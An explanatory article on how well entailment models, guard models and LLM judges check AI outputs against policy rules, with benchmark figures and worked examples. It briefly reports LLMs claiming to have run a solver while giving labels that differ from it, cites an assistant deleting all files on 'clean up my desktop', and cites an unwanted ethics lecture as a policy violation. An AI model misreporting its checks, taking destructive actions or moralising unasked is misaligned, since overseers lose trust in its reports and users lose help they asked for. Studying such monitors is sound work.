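# How Reliable Are Entailment Models as Judges of Whether AI Behavior Complies with Policy?

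## What is an entailment model, and how is it used to check a rule?

In textual entailment, also known as natural language inference (NLI), one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. The first text is called the premise, and the second is called the hypothesis. An entailment model is a classifier that labels such pairs. Most entailment models have a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while a chatbot has many billions.

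Organizations that deploy AI systems write policies for them, made up of rules such as "do not give medical advice". A busy system produces far more text than people can check, so developers use a second model, called a compliance judge, which takes in some behavior and a rule and returns a verdict. Entailment models could do this job because "does this response break this rule?" resembles "does this text support this statement?". But the two questions differ, since a response can comply with a policy without logically following from it. Few researchers have tested entailment models proper on AI policies, and much of the evidence comes from larger models that do the same job in a similar format.

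### The three labels

The usual labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained them in everyday terms in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions, such as "Two dogs are running through a field," without the photos. For each caption, they asked for three new ones: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

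- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be fully grown, and the caption mentions no stick.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The relation runs one way. Two dogs in a field entail animals outdoors, but animals outdoors could be cows.

The corpus holds about 570,000 pairs, with premises averaging 14 words and hypotheses 8. Annotators agreed least about the neutral label. The contradiction label depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same boat. Bowman and colleagues largely resolved this ambiguity by having both captions describe one photo. In a compliance check, the premise and hypothesis must also concern the same thing. Opening the hypothesis with "The response"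 ensures this, because the phrase can only refer to the text in the premise.

### From two texts to three probabilities

Entailment models are usually encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers (vectors) and do not write text of their own. The software splits premise and hypothesis into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence with a marker in between. In every layer the encoder updates each token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. The word "dose" in a hypothesis can thus draw on "200 mg" in the premise. After the last layer, a small classification step takes a vector that stands for the whole pair and computes three scores, z_E, z_N and z_C, one per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

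P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

The same formula gives the probabilities of the other two labels. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the label the annotators chose. This does not require the network to compare meanings, because learning any pattern in the wording that predicts the label also improves its score. A probability of 0.9 does not guarantee that the model is right nine times in ten.

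### Why any classification can become entailment

A conventional classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labeled examples and represents each category only as a number. Adding a category requires labeling new examples and training again. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) wrote each category as a sentence and used an entailment model to decide whether the text supported it. The topic "sports" became "this text is about sports", and a category for disaster relief became a statement that the people there need shelter. In a variant, they replaced the category's name with a dictionary definition. They trained the encoder BERT on general entailment data and, in the strictest test, on no examples of the categories.

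Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) claim in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* that any text classification task can be reduced to a choice between "entailed" and "not entailed", with neutral and contradiction merged into the latter. To sort "We need to raise tariffs" under economy or welfare, the model scores the hypotheses "This text is about economy" and "This text is about welfare" against it, and the text goes in the category with the higher score. Adding a category requires one new hypothesis. The drawback is that the model must run once for each hypothesis, so a long list of them takes a lot of computation.

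A company can add a policy rule by writing one more sentence, without retraining the model. This is most useful for rules about rare or novel behavior, where there are few recorded violations to train on.

One can phrase any yes-or-no question about a text as a hypothesis, but the model may still answer it badly. Laurer and colleagues point out that the crowd workers behind the standard entailment datasets were not writing hypotheses for typical classification tasks. They therefore added 28 ordinary classification datasets to the training data, which raised average performance by 9.4% on tasks the model had not seen. Newer kinds of model have also overtaken entailment models. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 classification datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The best entailment model averaged 0.60, against 0.72 for a much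 larger model built to rank search results.

### Two ways to frame compliance

Either the AI system's response or the policy can be the premise. When the response is the premise (the behavior-as-premise framing), the hypothesis describes what the rule forbids, such as "The response recommends a dose," and entailment means a violation. When the policy is the premise (the policy-as-premise framing), the hypothesis is a statement about the behavior, such as "This action is permitted," and entailment means compliance.

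Using the behavior as the premise suits existing models because the hypothesis is a short, plain sentence like the ones they were trained on. However, the model never receives the rule itself, only a hypothesis that a person wrote from it, so the verdict doesn't account for anything the hypothesis leaves out. For example, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote a rule against offering financial advice that expressly allows answers to general questions about investment. The obvious hypothesis, "The response offers financial advice", omits that exception.

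Using the policy as the premise preserves the exception. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) uses this definition of compliance. An AI agent complies with a privacy policy if the policy entails what the agent did with a piece of data, described by five elements: the data collected, the conditions of collection, the purposes of processing, the recipients and the retention period. To check compliance, several language models vote on a formal version of the policy, and state machines, rather than an entailment model, check the agent's data flows against that version.

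Some entailment encoders take policy text as the premise. One of them, *policyfx-nli*, tests whether a passage from a US Congressional Research Service report supports a statement about how a program affects some group, such as low-income families. This concerns the effects of public policy rather than compliance with it. A benchmark in *LOGicalThought* (2025) is closer to compliance. It draws on the rulebook of the game Dungeons & Dragons and supplies scenarios and rules together with hypotheses to test. The scenario is necessary because "This action is permitted" has no truth value until the premise or the hypothesis describes the action. The input therefore has to hold the facts as well as the rules, and its length is limited. Laurer and colleagues truncate inputs at 512 tokens, less than a page of ordinary prose, and *policyfx-nli* truncates them at 2,048. If the policy never mentions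 the action, the natural label is neutral, and the operator has to decide whether to treat the action as permitted.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's rule is "Do not recommend a dose of any medicine," which the operator has rewritten as the hypothesis "The response recommends a dose of a medicine." A user with a headache asks what to take, and the chatbot answers, "Take two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets every six hours." Suppose the model's three scores are 2.9 for entailment, 0.6 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 18.2, 1.8 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 20.3, gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

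To turn the probability into a verdict, the operator sets a threshold, the score above which the judge reports a violation. With the threshold at 0.70, the judge reports the ibuprofen answer as a violation.

Suppose the chatbot had instead answered, "The packet gives 400 mg as the usual adult dose, but ask a pharmacist." The model might return 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Entailment is still the most likely label, but the answer passes at a threshold of 0.70 and fails at 0.50, and the policy doesn't specify which threshold to use.

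Operators can use data to choose that number. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) does this for a different kind of judge, a general vision-language model that checks each action of a computer-operating agent before it runs. The model answers yes or no to whether the action should run now, and the system blocks the action when the probability of "no" reaches a threshold set on separate calibration cases. Raising the threshold blocks fewer good actions but lets more bad ones through.

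Some rules require behavior instead of forbidding it. For "Tell users with chest pain to call emergency services", the hypothesis would be "The response tells the user to call emergency services", and the violation score becomes 1 − P(entailment), so neutral and contradiction both count against the response.

### Several rules at once, and the case of Sparrow

A policy with twenty rules needs at least twenty hypotheses, and the operator has to combine the results. The simplest method is to take the maximum score and report a violation if it passes the threshold. Averaging the scores can hide a clear breach. Suppose the ibuprofen answer scores 0.90 on the dose rule, 0.20 on a rule against diagnosis and 0.02 on a rule against claiming to be human. Its mean is 0.37, so it ranks as better than a vaguer answer that scores 0.40 on all three. Taking the maximum avoids this problem but produces more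 false alarms as rules are added. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant responses on each of 23 rules, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 37% of fully compliant responses on at least one rule.

An early system used all of these methods for different purposes. Glaese and colleagues, at DeepMind, wrote 23 rules for a chatbot named Sparrow, including "Do not make statements which are threatening." They asked people to try to get the chatbot to break a particular rule and then record whether it had. They trained a classifier on those judgements to estimate, given a dialogue and one rule, the probability that Sparrow broke the rule at any point. They took the maximum across rules to decide whether a dialogue broke any rule, and used the mean in the reward for training Sparrow. To choose the best of several candidate replies, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities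 that Sparrow had followed each rule, which falls sharply when one breach is nearly certain. In the example above, the geometric mean is 0.43 for the ibuprofen answer and 0.60 for the vaguer one, which puts them back in the expected order.

Sparrow's classifier is a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No". It is not an entailment model, but it also takes two texts and returns a probability. Glaese and colleagues compared it with a general safety classifier trained on the same dialogues, with a single safe-or-unsafe label and no rule in the input. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random violation a higher violation score than a random compliant case, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier that received the rule reached 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. Human raters also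 agreed with one another more about specific rules than about a catch-all rule against harm. These results are decent evidence for checking rules one by one, but weaker evidence that a new rule needs no retraining, because the training and test dialogues came from one pool covering the same set of rules.

### Entailment models, guard models and LLM judges

Guard models and large language model (LLM) judges are two alternatives to entailment models for checking compliance. A guard model is trained to screen the inputs or outputs of an AI system. An LLM judge is a general LLM prompted to judge whether some behavior breaks a rule.

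| | Entailment model | Guard model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One premise and one hypothesis | A prompt, a response or both, with a fixed list of harms or with rules supplied at run time | Instructions, policy text and behavior in one prompt |
| Typical size | About 0.1 to 0.4 billion parameters | Mostly 1 to 10 billion, some much smaller | Usually larger, often undisclosed |
| Output | Probabilities for two or three labels | A verdict, often with the category of harm | Generated text containing a verdict, often with reasons |
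| Cost | Low per run, but one run per hypothesis | Moderate | Highest, and very uneven between models |

Guard models vary in how much of the policy they receive. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 uses a built-in taxonomy of harms and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes. Cloudflare chose it to detect unsafe topics in users' prompts, according to the company's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. Google's ShieldGemma takes rules in the prompt. The example in NVIDIA's *content safety* documentation gives the user's question, followed by rules such as one against hate speech. More recently, *AdaGuard* (2026) trained a guard model to return a separate verdict for each policy it receives.

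An LLM judge needs no special training. The software company Mozilla.ai publishes a template in its *Prompt & Content Catalog* with instructions for checking whether a text adheres to a policy and a slot for the policy. This flexibility makes LLM judges slower and more expensive to run. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) mainly studied small commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, on the grounds that the largest models are too slow for routine checking. Price is also a poor guide to quality. *SafePyramid* (2026) gave leading LLMs policies to enforce and found similar performance at very different costs. An LLM's verdicts can also be unreadable. In the study of small judges, parsing failures reduced the usable items for Gemini-3-Flash from 300 to 245. An entailment model always returns probabilities, though they may not be reliable.

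### CrossingGuard, an entailment guardrail

Lee Miller's *CrossingGuard-NLI* (2025) describes a family of entailment encoders built to check prompts against an operator's guardrails. The premise is the user's prompt and the hypothesis is the guardrail, so the models screen what people ask of an AI system. Using them to check the system's answers would be a further step, since the premises in the training data were prompts. In Miller's demonstration, the guardrail is "The prompt requests information about a corporate executive incident at a public event." A question about a chief executive caught on camera at a Coldplay concert scores 99.9% for entailment. A sales message about data pipelines scores 99.7% for contradiction rather than neutral, which makes sense because the guardrail is a statement about the prompt, and a prompt that plainly does something else makes that statement false.

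The largest model has 0.4 billion parameters and, according to Miller's model card, *CrossingGuard Large*, handles about 361 pairs a second on a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, it could check roughly 16 prompts a second against a policy of 23 rules. Its use is modest so far, with 124 downloads in the month the card records. Laurer and colleagues' older general-purpose entailment classifiers had passed 55 million downloads by the end of 2023, though it is unclear from that count how many users were checking rules.

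Miller advises operators to start each hypothesis with a phrase such as "The prompt" or "The user", follow it with a verb of intent, and test it on real or synthetic cases before relying on it. So a new rule still needs test data, even though it may not need training data. In one of Miller's examples, the request was "Can you put on some Andrew Hill for me?" The model assigned 99.8% to the hypothesis that the user wants to play music, but also 71.0% to the incorrect hypothesis that the user wants to send a message. Miller suspects that the model responded to a sequence of words common in requests to contact someone.

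The slip is harmless when the software is sorting requests, because it takes the highest score and plays the music. A compliance check compares the score for each rule with a threshold separately, so at 0.70 a rule against sending messages would have fired. Aarab's benchmark, like Laurer and colleagues' tariff example, picks the best-scoring label from a list. A good result there shows that a model can rank hypotheses against each other, but checking a rule also requires the score for a single hypothesis to fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

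## Is complying with a policy the same thing as entailment?

Complying with a policy is not the same thing as entailment, although the two are close for some rules. A policy sets out what an AI system ought to do, and a description of what the system did can't support or refute that. Some rules can be rewritten as hypotheses with almost no loss of content, but others lose most of it.

### A benchmark item next to a real rule

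Bowman and colleagues' caption corpus, SNLI, pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport." All five annotators chose entailment. Labeling this pair correctly requires little more than the fact that soccer is a sport.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a more varied dataset of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. The pairs are harder but have the same form. In one pair, the premise is that a controller in Boston received a third transmission from American 11 at 8:34, and the hypothesis is the same claim without the time.

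The first version of the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, includes this rule: "The model should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity." OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrates it with a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. Refusing complies with the rule, and listing methods breaks it. If the list is the premise and "The response facilitates illegal activity" is the hypothesis, a model has to know that shoplifting is illegal and that such tips help a thief, which isn't much harder than knowing that soccer is a sport.

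But OpenAI adds that legality can depend on where the developer and the user are. If a user asks how to grow cannabis at home, the same answer may break the rule in one country and comply in another. If the conversation doesn't reveal the country, skill at comparing two texts isn't enough to decide whether the answer complies.

The vocabulary differs too. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs, such as "should", in under 1% of SNLI pairs and 28% of MultiNLI pairs. The word "if" appeared in 4% and 15%, respectively. Training on MultiNLI therefore exposes a model to at least some of the grammar of rules. But the 28% figure overstates how much the model could learn about duties, because it includes all modal verbs, and "can", "will" and "would" usually express ability or time.

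### "Must", "may" and "should"

Obligations and permissions have their own patterns of inference, which philosophers study as deontic logic. For example, "The assistant must cite a source" entails "The assistant may cite a source", but not the reverse.

Permissions are awkward for a judge because no response can violate one. Suppose a policy contains the sentence "The assistant may discuss alcohol with adults." Responses about wine and about tea both comply. The sentence matters mainly because most readers would take it to forbid discussing alcohol with children, although it does not strictly entail that. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study of how modal words affect language models' judgements, notes that deontic logic has long struggled to settle who may act and under what conditions.

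How binding "should" is depends on information outside the sentence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The ban on facilitating illegal activity appeared among the rules and used "should not", but a tip about tone could use the same verb. A model given only the sentence cannot tell a firm rule from a default.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested deontic inferences directly in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave five LLMs 640 sentence pairs built from eleven patterns, such as "You are not permitted to litter" with "It is mandatory not to litter", and asked whether the first sentence entailed the second. GPT-4o scored 84%, and 97% after seeing one worked example of each pattern. Most of the models had trouble inferring that an obligatory action is permitted, but they tended to accept the logically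 equivalent inference that an action that is not permitted is not obligatory.

Part of that failure may be due to the test. In one pair, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the hypothesis is "You can choose to take care of your health." GPT-4o rejected the entailment because a duty leaves no choice, and many people would agree. In deontic logic, "may" means only that no rule forbids the action, while in conversation it usually suggests that declining is fine too. A policy writer and a judge can easily read "may" differently.

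The models also tended to accept that "You must tell the truth" entails "You must tell the truth or lie." Standard deontic logic allows this inference, but Ozeki and colleagues marked it as wrong because it conflicts with how people understand duties. A judge that replaced the first rule with the second would count a lie as compliant.

The result on unusual rules is probably the most worrying for compliance, because operators often write rules that look odd out of context, such as one forbidding a bank's chatbot to quote interest rates. GPT-4o scored 94% on pairs that fitted common sense and 72% on pairs that went against it, such as those stating that nobody has to care for their children. The LLMs in the study date from 2024, so newer ones probably do better. The study did not test entailment encoders.

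### Conditions and exceptions

To apply the rule "Do not give medical advice unless the user says they are a clinician," an entailment model would have to check whether the response gives medical advice and whether the user said in an earlier message that they are a clinician, then combine the two findings.

An entailment model would also have to avoid a common fallacy. If a policy requires a safety warning for users under 18, and the user is 30, it does not follow that the response needs no warning, because another rule may require one. Ozeki and colleagues tested LLMs on this pattern. In their example, first-year students must submit assignments, Mia is not a first-year student, and the invalid conclusion is that Mia need not submit them. The LLMs did particularly badly on such items, which contain negations in both the premise and the conclusion.

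Research on contracts provides evidence about how an actual entailment model handles exceptions. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the receiving party may share some confidential information with some of its employees. For each pair, a model has to choose entailment, contradiction or "not mentioned", and for the first two it must also identify the sentences or list items that justify the choice. The premise is the whole contract, which averages about 2,250 tokens.

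Contracts often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it. One agreement forbids disclosure "to any person or entity, except its employees or partners". The full sentence entails the hypothesis that information may be shared with employees, although the first half alone contradicts it. Koreeda and Manning trained a BERT encoder on the contracts and measured how such exceptions affected its accuracy. When the correct answer was the more common one for that hypothesis, accuracy stayed at 90% or above. When it was the rarer one, accuracy was 77% without an exception in the same passage and 40% with one. For exceptions elsewhere in the contract, accuracy was 72% without one and 0% with one. The 0% comes from only a few cases, perhaps four, but the encoder seems to have defaulted to the more common answer.

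### Duties broken by omission

ContractNLI covers only the part of a compliance check that establishes what the contract requires. One of its hypotheses is that the receiving party must return or destroy some confidential information when the agreement ends. Entailment here means that the contract imposes this duty. Checking whether the party fulfilled it requires evidence of what the party did, which the contract doesn't contain.

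Checking the events is also hard when the breach is an omission. Suppose a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. The user writes, "Are you a real person?", and the chatbot replies, "I'm Sam, and I'm happy to help with your order." The reply contains no statement that the chatbot withheld a disclosure, so an entailment model has to identify the question as triggering the duty and check the whole reply to establish that the disclosure is missing.

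Training on captions teaches a model to treat whatever the text omits as unknown. A caption describes only part of a photo, so one that mentions no hat leaves open whether the man is wearing one. But a chatbot's reply is complete, so if the text contains no disclosure, the chatbot made none. The right label for "The response discloses that it comes from an AI" is then contradiction, but a model that treats the reply like a caption will choose neutral.

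### Whole conversations, evaluative words and conflicts

Some rules concern a pattern across several turns. Under "Do not ask for the user's phone number more than once", a second request breaks the rule only because of the first. The premise then has to be the whole conversation, which may exceed the model's input limit. In ContractNLI, 86% of the contracts exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so Koreeda and Manning split them into overlapping windows and combined the scores. This works well if one window contains all the evidence. With the phone number rule, each window might contain only one request and look compliant.

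Applying an evaluative word such as "misleading" requires a standard that the text doesn't supply. Suppose a sales assistant for a company that opened last week writes, "We have never raised our prices." The sentence is true. To infer "The response is misleading", a model would have to know the company's age, work out what a customer would conclude, and decide that the difference between that conclusion and the facts matters.

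OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example from a section on assuming good intentions. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply mentions that the industry is heavily regulated and then offers a plan. The violating reply opens by asking the user to consider ethical questions. Those questions would suit a user who had asked about ethics, so the reply violates the policy by emphasizing them to a user who asked for a business plan.

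Rules can also conflict. OpenAI has a policy against abuse, but a model should generally go along with a user who asks for a roast, because the request outranks that policy. Given the roast and the hypothesis "The response insults the user", an entailment model would correctly return entailment, but treating that as a violation would be wrong. The judge has to account for what the user asked for, how the instructions rank, and whether the user's wording was enough to override the default, since context alone can shift OpenAI's defaults on tone but only explicit instructions can override its defaults on truthfulness.

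### What "neutral" means depends on the rule

In a compliance check, the neutral label can point to opposite verdicts.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis | What neutral suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not recommend a dose" | The response | "The response recommends a dose" | Compliance |
| "Disclose that you are an AI when asked" | The conversation | "The response discloses that it comes from an AI" | Breach by omission, if the user asked |
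| "Do not facilitate illegal activity" | The conversation | "This activity is illegal where the user lives" | Missing evidence |
| A list of everything the system may do | The policy | "This action is permitted" | Violation |
| A list of everything the system must not do | The policy | "This action is permitted" | Compliance |

AudAgent, a privacy checker built by Zheng and colleagues, requires the policy to entail the agent's handling of data, so handling that the policy doesn't address fails the check. Zheng and colleagues found this requirement too weak for some data. Many privacy policies contain no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive items such as social security numbers, so AudAgent blocks operations on these regardless of what the policy says.

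Merging labels can hide the difference between a prohibition and a gap in the policy. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for LLMs, reuses ContractNLI with two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". The "unsupported" label covers both excerpts that contradict an assertion and excerpts about something else. Two labels are enough for a lawyer who wants to know whether a clause supports a claim, but an operator also needs to know whether the policy forbids an action or doesn't address it, because a gap may call for a new rule.

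No single way of turning labels into verdicts will therefore work for a whole policy. The operator has to choose one for each rule and check separately whether each duty was triggered. Otherwise, the judge will wrongly flag a chatbot for not disclosing that it is an AI whenever nobody asked.

### How often LLMs miss the neutral label

All of this assumes that the model returns neutral when it should. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found that LLMs often don't. They relabeled pairs of contract excerpts and hypotheses from ContractNLI by a strict logical standard. An excerpt entails a hypothesis if the excerpt cannot be true while the hypothesis is false, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral. Under this standard, 71 entailments and 18 contradictions became neutral, while 18 neutral pairs became entailments or contradictions.

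In one pair, the premise limits the use of information to the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the hypothesis limits it to the purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues count this as neutral because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. They also reworded some neutral hypotheses so that the premise settled them, and added these variants to the set. The paper's counts are hard to reconcile because it describes 400 relabeled examples, but the label totals add up to 500, and the enlarged set has 610.

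Five LLMs then labeled the pairs, with the annotators' guidelines as the prompt. Every model's most common error was labeling a neutral pair as entailment, which happened in 12% to 30% of all pairs. About half the pairs were neutral, so the rate among neutral pairs was roughly twice as high. The models made the opposite error, labeling an entailment pair as neutral, in 1% to 10% of all pairs.

In another condition, each LLM translated the pair into formal logic and wrote code for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Z3 then determined the label. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the LLM alone, followed by the figure with Z3.

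| Model | Neutral labeled as entailment | Entailment labeled as neutral | Accuracy | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% → 3.9% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 63.1% → 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% → 1.1% | 9.8% → 21.5% | 68.4% → 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% → 8.2% | 6.5% → 18.1% | 66.0% → 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 14.9% | 65.1% → 48.3% | 15.6% |
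| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% → 11.3% | 4.2% → 27.3% | 55.9% → 42.1% | 28.7% |

The solver reduced false entailments for every model, but it also missed more real ones, and accuracy rose only for Claude. Unusable code explains part of the loss for the other four. All of Claude's code was usable, so its figures give the cleanest comparison. For Claude, the drop in false entailments clearly outweighed the additional misses.

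Wang and colleagues also had the LLMs work from the formal version and report a label as if they had run the solver, Z3. Claude's accuracy rose to 83%. But all the models sometimes reported labels that differed from Z3's, from 15% of cases for GPT-OSS to 53% for Qwen (29% when invalid inputs are excluded). So an LLM judge that claims to have checked a rule formally may not have done so.

The strict standard probably inflates the error rates. One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues say this does not entail that confidential information may include spoken information, but most readers would think it does. Their annotators agreed on only 81% of pairs, and most disagreements were between entailment and neutral. Still, the LLMs often departed from the strict guidelines even though the prompt included them, which should concern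 anyone who words a policy carefully.

False entailments produce false alarms when the behavior is the premise, but when the policy is the premise, they lead the judge to approve actions that the policy never permitted, which is usually worse. Entailment encoders trained on SNLI or MultiNLI may well tend to make the same error, because they learned from the labels of ordinary readers, but this is an inference, since the study didn't test any entailment encoders.

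### Does a judge need the rule's purpose?

People often interpret a rule in light of its purpose, so going beyond the text can be reasonable. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) varied text and purpose separately in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers.

- A guest with an unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose.
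- A blind guest with a well-trained guide dog violates only the text.
- A guest with a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose.
- A guest without an animal violates neither.

In an experiment that ended in January 2025, 115 people and four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged four such cases for each of four rules. They rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Some received stories that were already online, and others received new stories that the LLMs could not have seen in training. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every LLM, with both old and new stories. For the LLMs, violating the text raised the rating by roughly 2.6 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised it by 1.7 to 3.2. Nunes and colleagues later tested four smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku,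 under varied prompts, and found a median correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings.

These results favor telling a judge each rule's purpose. People's verdicts depend on that purpose, so a judge that works from the text alone will sometimes disagree with the people who wrote the rule. LLMs can evidently use the purpose too. OpenAI also wants its models to follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions, and uses the Model Spec's statement of goals to resolve ambiguities.

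The case against judging by a rule's purpose is mostly about predictability. OpenAI itself argues that specific rules reduce variation across similar prompts and make behavior easier to understand. A judge that can excuse a breach because it did no harm can be less consistent, and may be easier to persuade. Inferring a purpose also introduces the kind of unstated assumption that Wang and colleagues count as an error. People themselves rely more on the text when they have time to think. In earlier data that Nunes and colleagues used for comparison, participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose than those who had to answer within four seconds.

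The experiments also measured agreement with people, which is not the same as enforcing a rule correctly. The stories stated each rule's purpose, but a hypothesis such as "The guest brought a dog" does not, so an entailment model that received only this hypothesis would flag the guide dog and pass the monkey. An operator who foresees such cases can write "No pets, except assistance animals" and leave less to the judge, so purpose seems most useful for cases that nobody foresaw.

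### Which rules can become plain statements?

A careful operator can address some of these difficulties by rewriting rules as plain factual statements, which entailment models handle best. This works for rules about something visible in a single response, such as "Do not recommend a dose" or "Do not include links."

Conditions, exceptions and omissions take more work. The rule on medical advice can be split into "The response gives medical advice" and "The user says they are a clinician", with ordinary software reporting a violation if the first is true and the second is not. Each statement is about as plain as a benchmark item, and the model no longer has to handle the "unless". The duty to disclose can likewise be split into one statement about whether the duty applies and another about whether the response makes the disclosure. For the phone number rule, the model can check each turn for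 a request while the software counts them. But each extra statement adds a chance for error. If the model labels each of two statements correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time.

An operator can resolve a few conflicts by rewriting rules, for example as "The response insults a user who did not ask for it." But a policy with 23 rules has 253 pairs that might conflict, and users' requests can conflict with any rule. Rewriting also can't supply missing facts, such as the country where someone wants to grow cannabis.

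Evaluative rules are hard to rewrite this way. An operator could replace "misleading" with "contains a false statement", but then the true but misleading sentence about prices would pass. Adding more signs of misleading text to the rule would catch more cases but move it further from what its author meant.

The same is true of rules that require balancing considerations. Under OpenAI's guidance on side effects, a model has to weigh finishing the task quickly against considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. In an example from the OpenAI specification, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. An entailment model could check the statement "The assistant deleted files", but that statement is also true of many acceptable clean-ups.

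## How well do entailment models do on the nearest tasks?

Entailment models do well when the hypothesis states a plain fact. One small model matched an LLM judge at grading answers to factual questions, and another beat a commercial detector at finding hate speech, without any training on hate speech. They are much less reliable when the hypothesis calls for inference or judgement, as many policy rules do.

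### Marking answers against a reference

The best result for entailment models comes from question answering. In *Revisiting NLI* (2025), Balamurali and Cheng had five LLMs answer 120 questions from each of five datasets, which cover subjects such as medicine and trivia. Three people judged whether each of the 3,000 answers matched a reference answer, and the majority decided. Any two of the three people usually agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

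The judge was Laurer and colleagues' general-purpose entailment classifier, used without further training. The premise was the question with the LLM's answer, and the hypothesis was the question with the reference answer. For example, one question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference answer was "yes", and an LLM's answer was that both were American. An entailment model can accept that answer, which a program that looks for matching words would reject.

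Balamurali and Cheng also added a lexical signal, which is 1 if the reference answer appears word for word in the LLM's answer and 0 otherwise. They fitted a logistic regression on 5,000 separate questions to combine this signal with the entailment probability. The table compares the judges by how often they agreed with people and by Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

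| Judge | Kind | Agreement with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model with lexical signal | Entailment model | 84.5% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| Entailment model alone | Entailment model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| BEM | Small model trained to compare answers | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM judge | 56.2% | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 28.6% | 0.06 |

The abstract gives a higher accuracy of 89.9%, which matches none of the accuracies in the results. ROUGE-L rejected nearly every answer and still agreed with people 29% of the time, which implies that people accepted about 73% of the answers. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore have scored about 73%, which is the baseline for the accuracies in the table.

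The entailment model is much cheaper than GPT-4o by Balamurali and Cheng's estimate, which uses the number of active parameters as a stand-in for cost. The entailment model has about 0.4 billion, roughly 500 times fewer than the approximately 200 billion they assumed for GPT-4o.

But the comparison put the LLM judges at a disadvantage, because they had to output only a 0 or 1 without reasoning first. Balamurali and Cheng blame this restriction for Llama's poor result. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a current LLM that was allowed to reason would probably do better. Scores also varied by subject, with the best judges scoring above 90% on questions about Wikipedia articles but only 65% to 74% on medical ones.

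A few policy rules resemble this task. For example, "Tell users with chest pain to call emergency services" specifies what the response must contain, much as a reference answer does. But most rules don't come with a model answer, and the task did not include any rules that depend on tone or intent.

### Finding hate speech without training on it

Content moderation is closer to compliance because the judge has to decide whether a text is of a prohibited kind. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) used BART-MNLI, an entailment model trained on MultiNLI but not on hate speech data. The premise was a post and the hypothesis was "That contains hate speech." They ignored the neutral score and counted a post as hate speech whenever entailment scored at least as high as contradiction.

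The main test was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 artificial examples in 29 categories. Some categories are types of hate speech, and others are harmless texts that a detector could mistake for it. The entailment model scored 79.4%. An earlier version of Google's Perspective, a commercial detector, had scored 76.6%, and two BERT models trained on hate speech data had scored 60.2% and 63.2%.

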